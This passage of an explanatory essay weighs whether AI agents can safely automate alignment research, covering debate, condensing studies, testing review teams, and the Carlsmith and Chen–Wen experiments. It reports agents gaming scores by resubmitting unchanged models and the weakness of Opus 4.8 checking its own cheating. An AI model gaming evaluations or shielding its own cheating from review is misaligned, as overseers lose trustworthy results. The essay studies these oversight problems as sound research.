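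Those correlations come from tasks with known answers and may be higher for safety assessments. The benefit also shrinks if the person reads only the agent's summary of a hundred papers, because they then repeat any mistake the agent made in combining them.

### Ways to make the judgement easier

#### Splitting it into parts

A complicated judgement may be easier to check in pieces. In one method, called debate, two AI agents argue about a claim until their disagreement comes down to a single point. A person then judges that point, without having to understand the whole argument.

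Some pieces will still be fuzzy. For example, experts might also disagree about how far results from a deliberately misbehaving model apply to the next real one. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Combining the answers is also difficult. Ten people could each judge one of the ten papers correctly, and their combined estimate would still be 99.9% if nobody accounted for the theory the papers share.

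#### Training on tasks with known answers

Agents could learn from a similar task that people can check. For example, a developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements. The developer also can't confirm that the skill carries over without a way to judge the new tests, and the lack of one was the original problem.

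#### Condensing the research

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read closely. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and those studies would score higher the more conclusions it predicted correctly.

With fewer studies, reviewers would have fewer dependencies to track and might more easily notice an assumption the studies share. But the score rewards agreement with the original research even if that research was wrong. If all ten papers relied on a false theory, a condensed version that repeated it could score perfectly. Asking an agent to pick out the most important existing papers has a similar weakness, because reviewers then have to trust its choice.

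#### Testing review teams on finished research

An organisation can measure how well a review team works by giving it questions that researchers have already settled. The AI must not have seen the answers, so the results have to be newer than its training data. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving such questions to non-experts assisted by AI agents, and varying how the teams divide and review the work. In another version, one group hides errors in a set of papers and a second group tries to find them.

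This is the most practical of the four proposals, because it would measure error rates for people, models and teams. The main doubt is whether those rates would apply to a real safety assessment. Questions with settled answers are likely to be easier, and planted errors may be easier to find than errors that survive training on human approval. A team could therefore pass such a test and still fail on harder work, although failing the test would clearly show that the team isn't ready.

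### The case for automating the research anyway

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, mainly because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies in a test. Much other alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments and test their interpretations with new ones. People have a good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology, but a weaker one with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they rely mostly on thinking and arguing.

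Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Agents could run many experiments on debate and other review methods. For example, they could test whether physicists who know little string theory can use AI to reproduce recent results in that field.

Reviewers can examine how an agent works as well as what it produces. If people can check problems at two levels of difficulty, they can train an agent on the easier level and test it on the harder one. Success would be some evidence that the agent can handle a third level that people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of inference unproven, but Carlsmith expects many experiments to make it more reliable.

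Carlsmith's goal is limited to agents that match the best human researchers, which could then work on the problem of superintelligence. Leike makes a similar argument and adds that people will be able to read and understand research at a human level. But people can understand a paper and still miss its errors, as the experiment with Greek teachers showed for a much simpler task. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on reviewing methods that year focused on them.

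#### Results on measurable problems

Experiments support the optimistic view for research whose success can be measured. Wen and colleagues scored methods on a scale from 0 (no improvement over the weak supervisor) to 1 (matching a strong model trained on correct answers). Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days with existing methods. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

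Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) respond directly to Bowkis and colleagues in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They accept that automating hard-to-supervise research can be dangerous, and limit their experiment to problems that already have tests. AI agents worked on ten such problems, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each one, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, but the agents, unlike the researchers, could revise their methods after seeing the scores.

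The experiment also included a small version of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. In such audits, one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model assesses the response, so both scores could contain errors that the models share.

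The search for cheating had the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, and the agents under review were also Opus 4.8. The true number could be higher if Opus 4.8 fails to recognise some of its own ways of cheating.

An agent in this experiment cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people then refine the best ones. Wen and colleagues also expect designing good tests to become the main human task. In both cases, people would spend less time reviewing individual results and more time deciding what counts as success. Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgement about proxies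 difficult.

#### The remaining disagreement

Neither experiment asked agents to combine evidence to judge whether a model was safe, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Carlsmith also accepts that safety assessments are partly conceptual, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together, and that a serious mistake in an assessment might leave no second chance.

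The disagreement is largely about how much of this conceptual work must come before agents can match the best human researchers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental work will be enough to reach that point, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues expect hard judgements from the start, because even routine experiments involve them and every new model needs a safety assessment before it can be used in the research.
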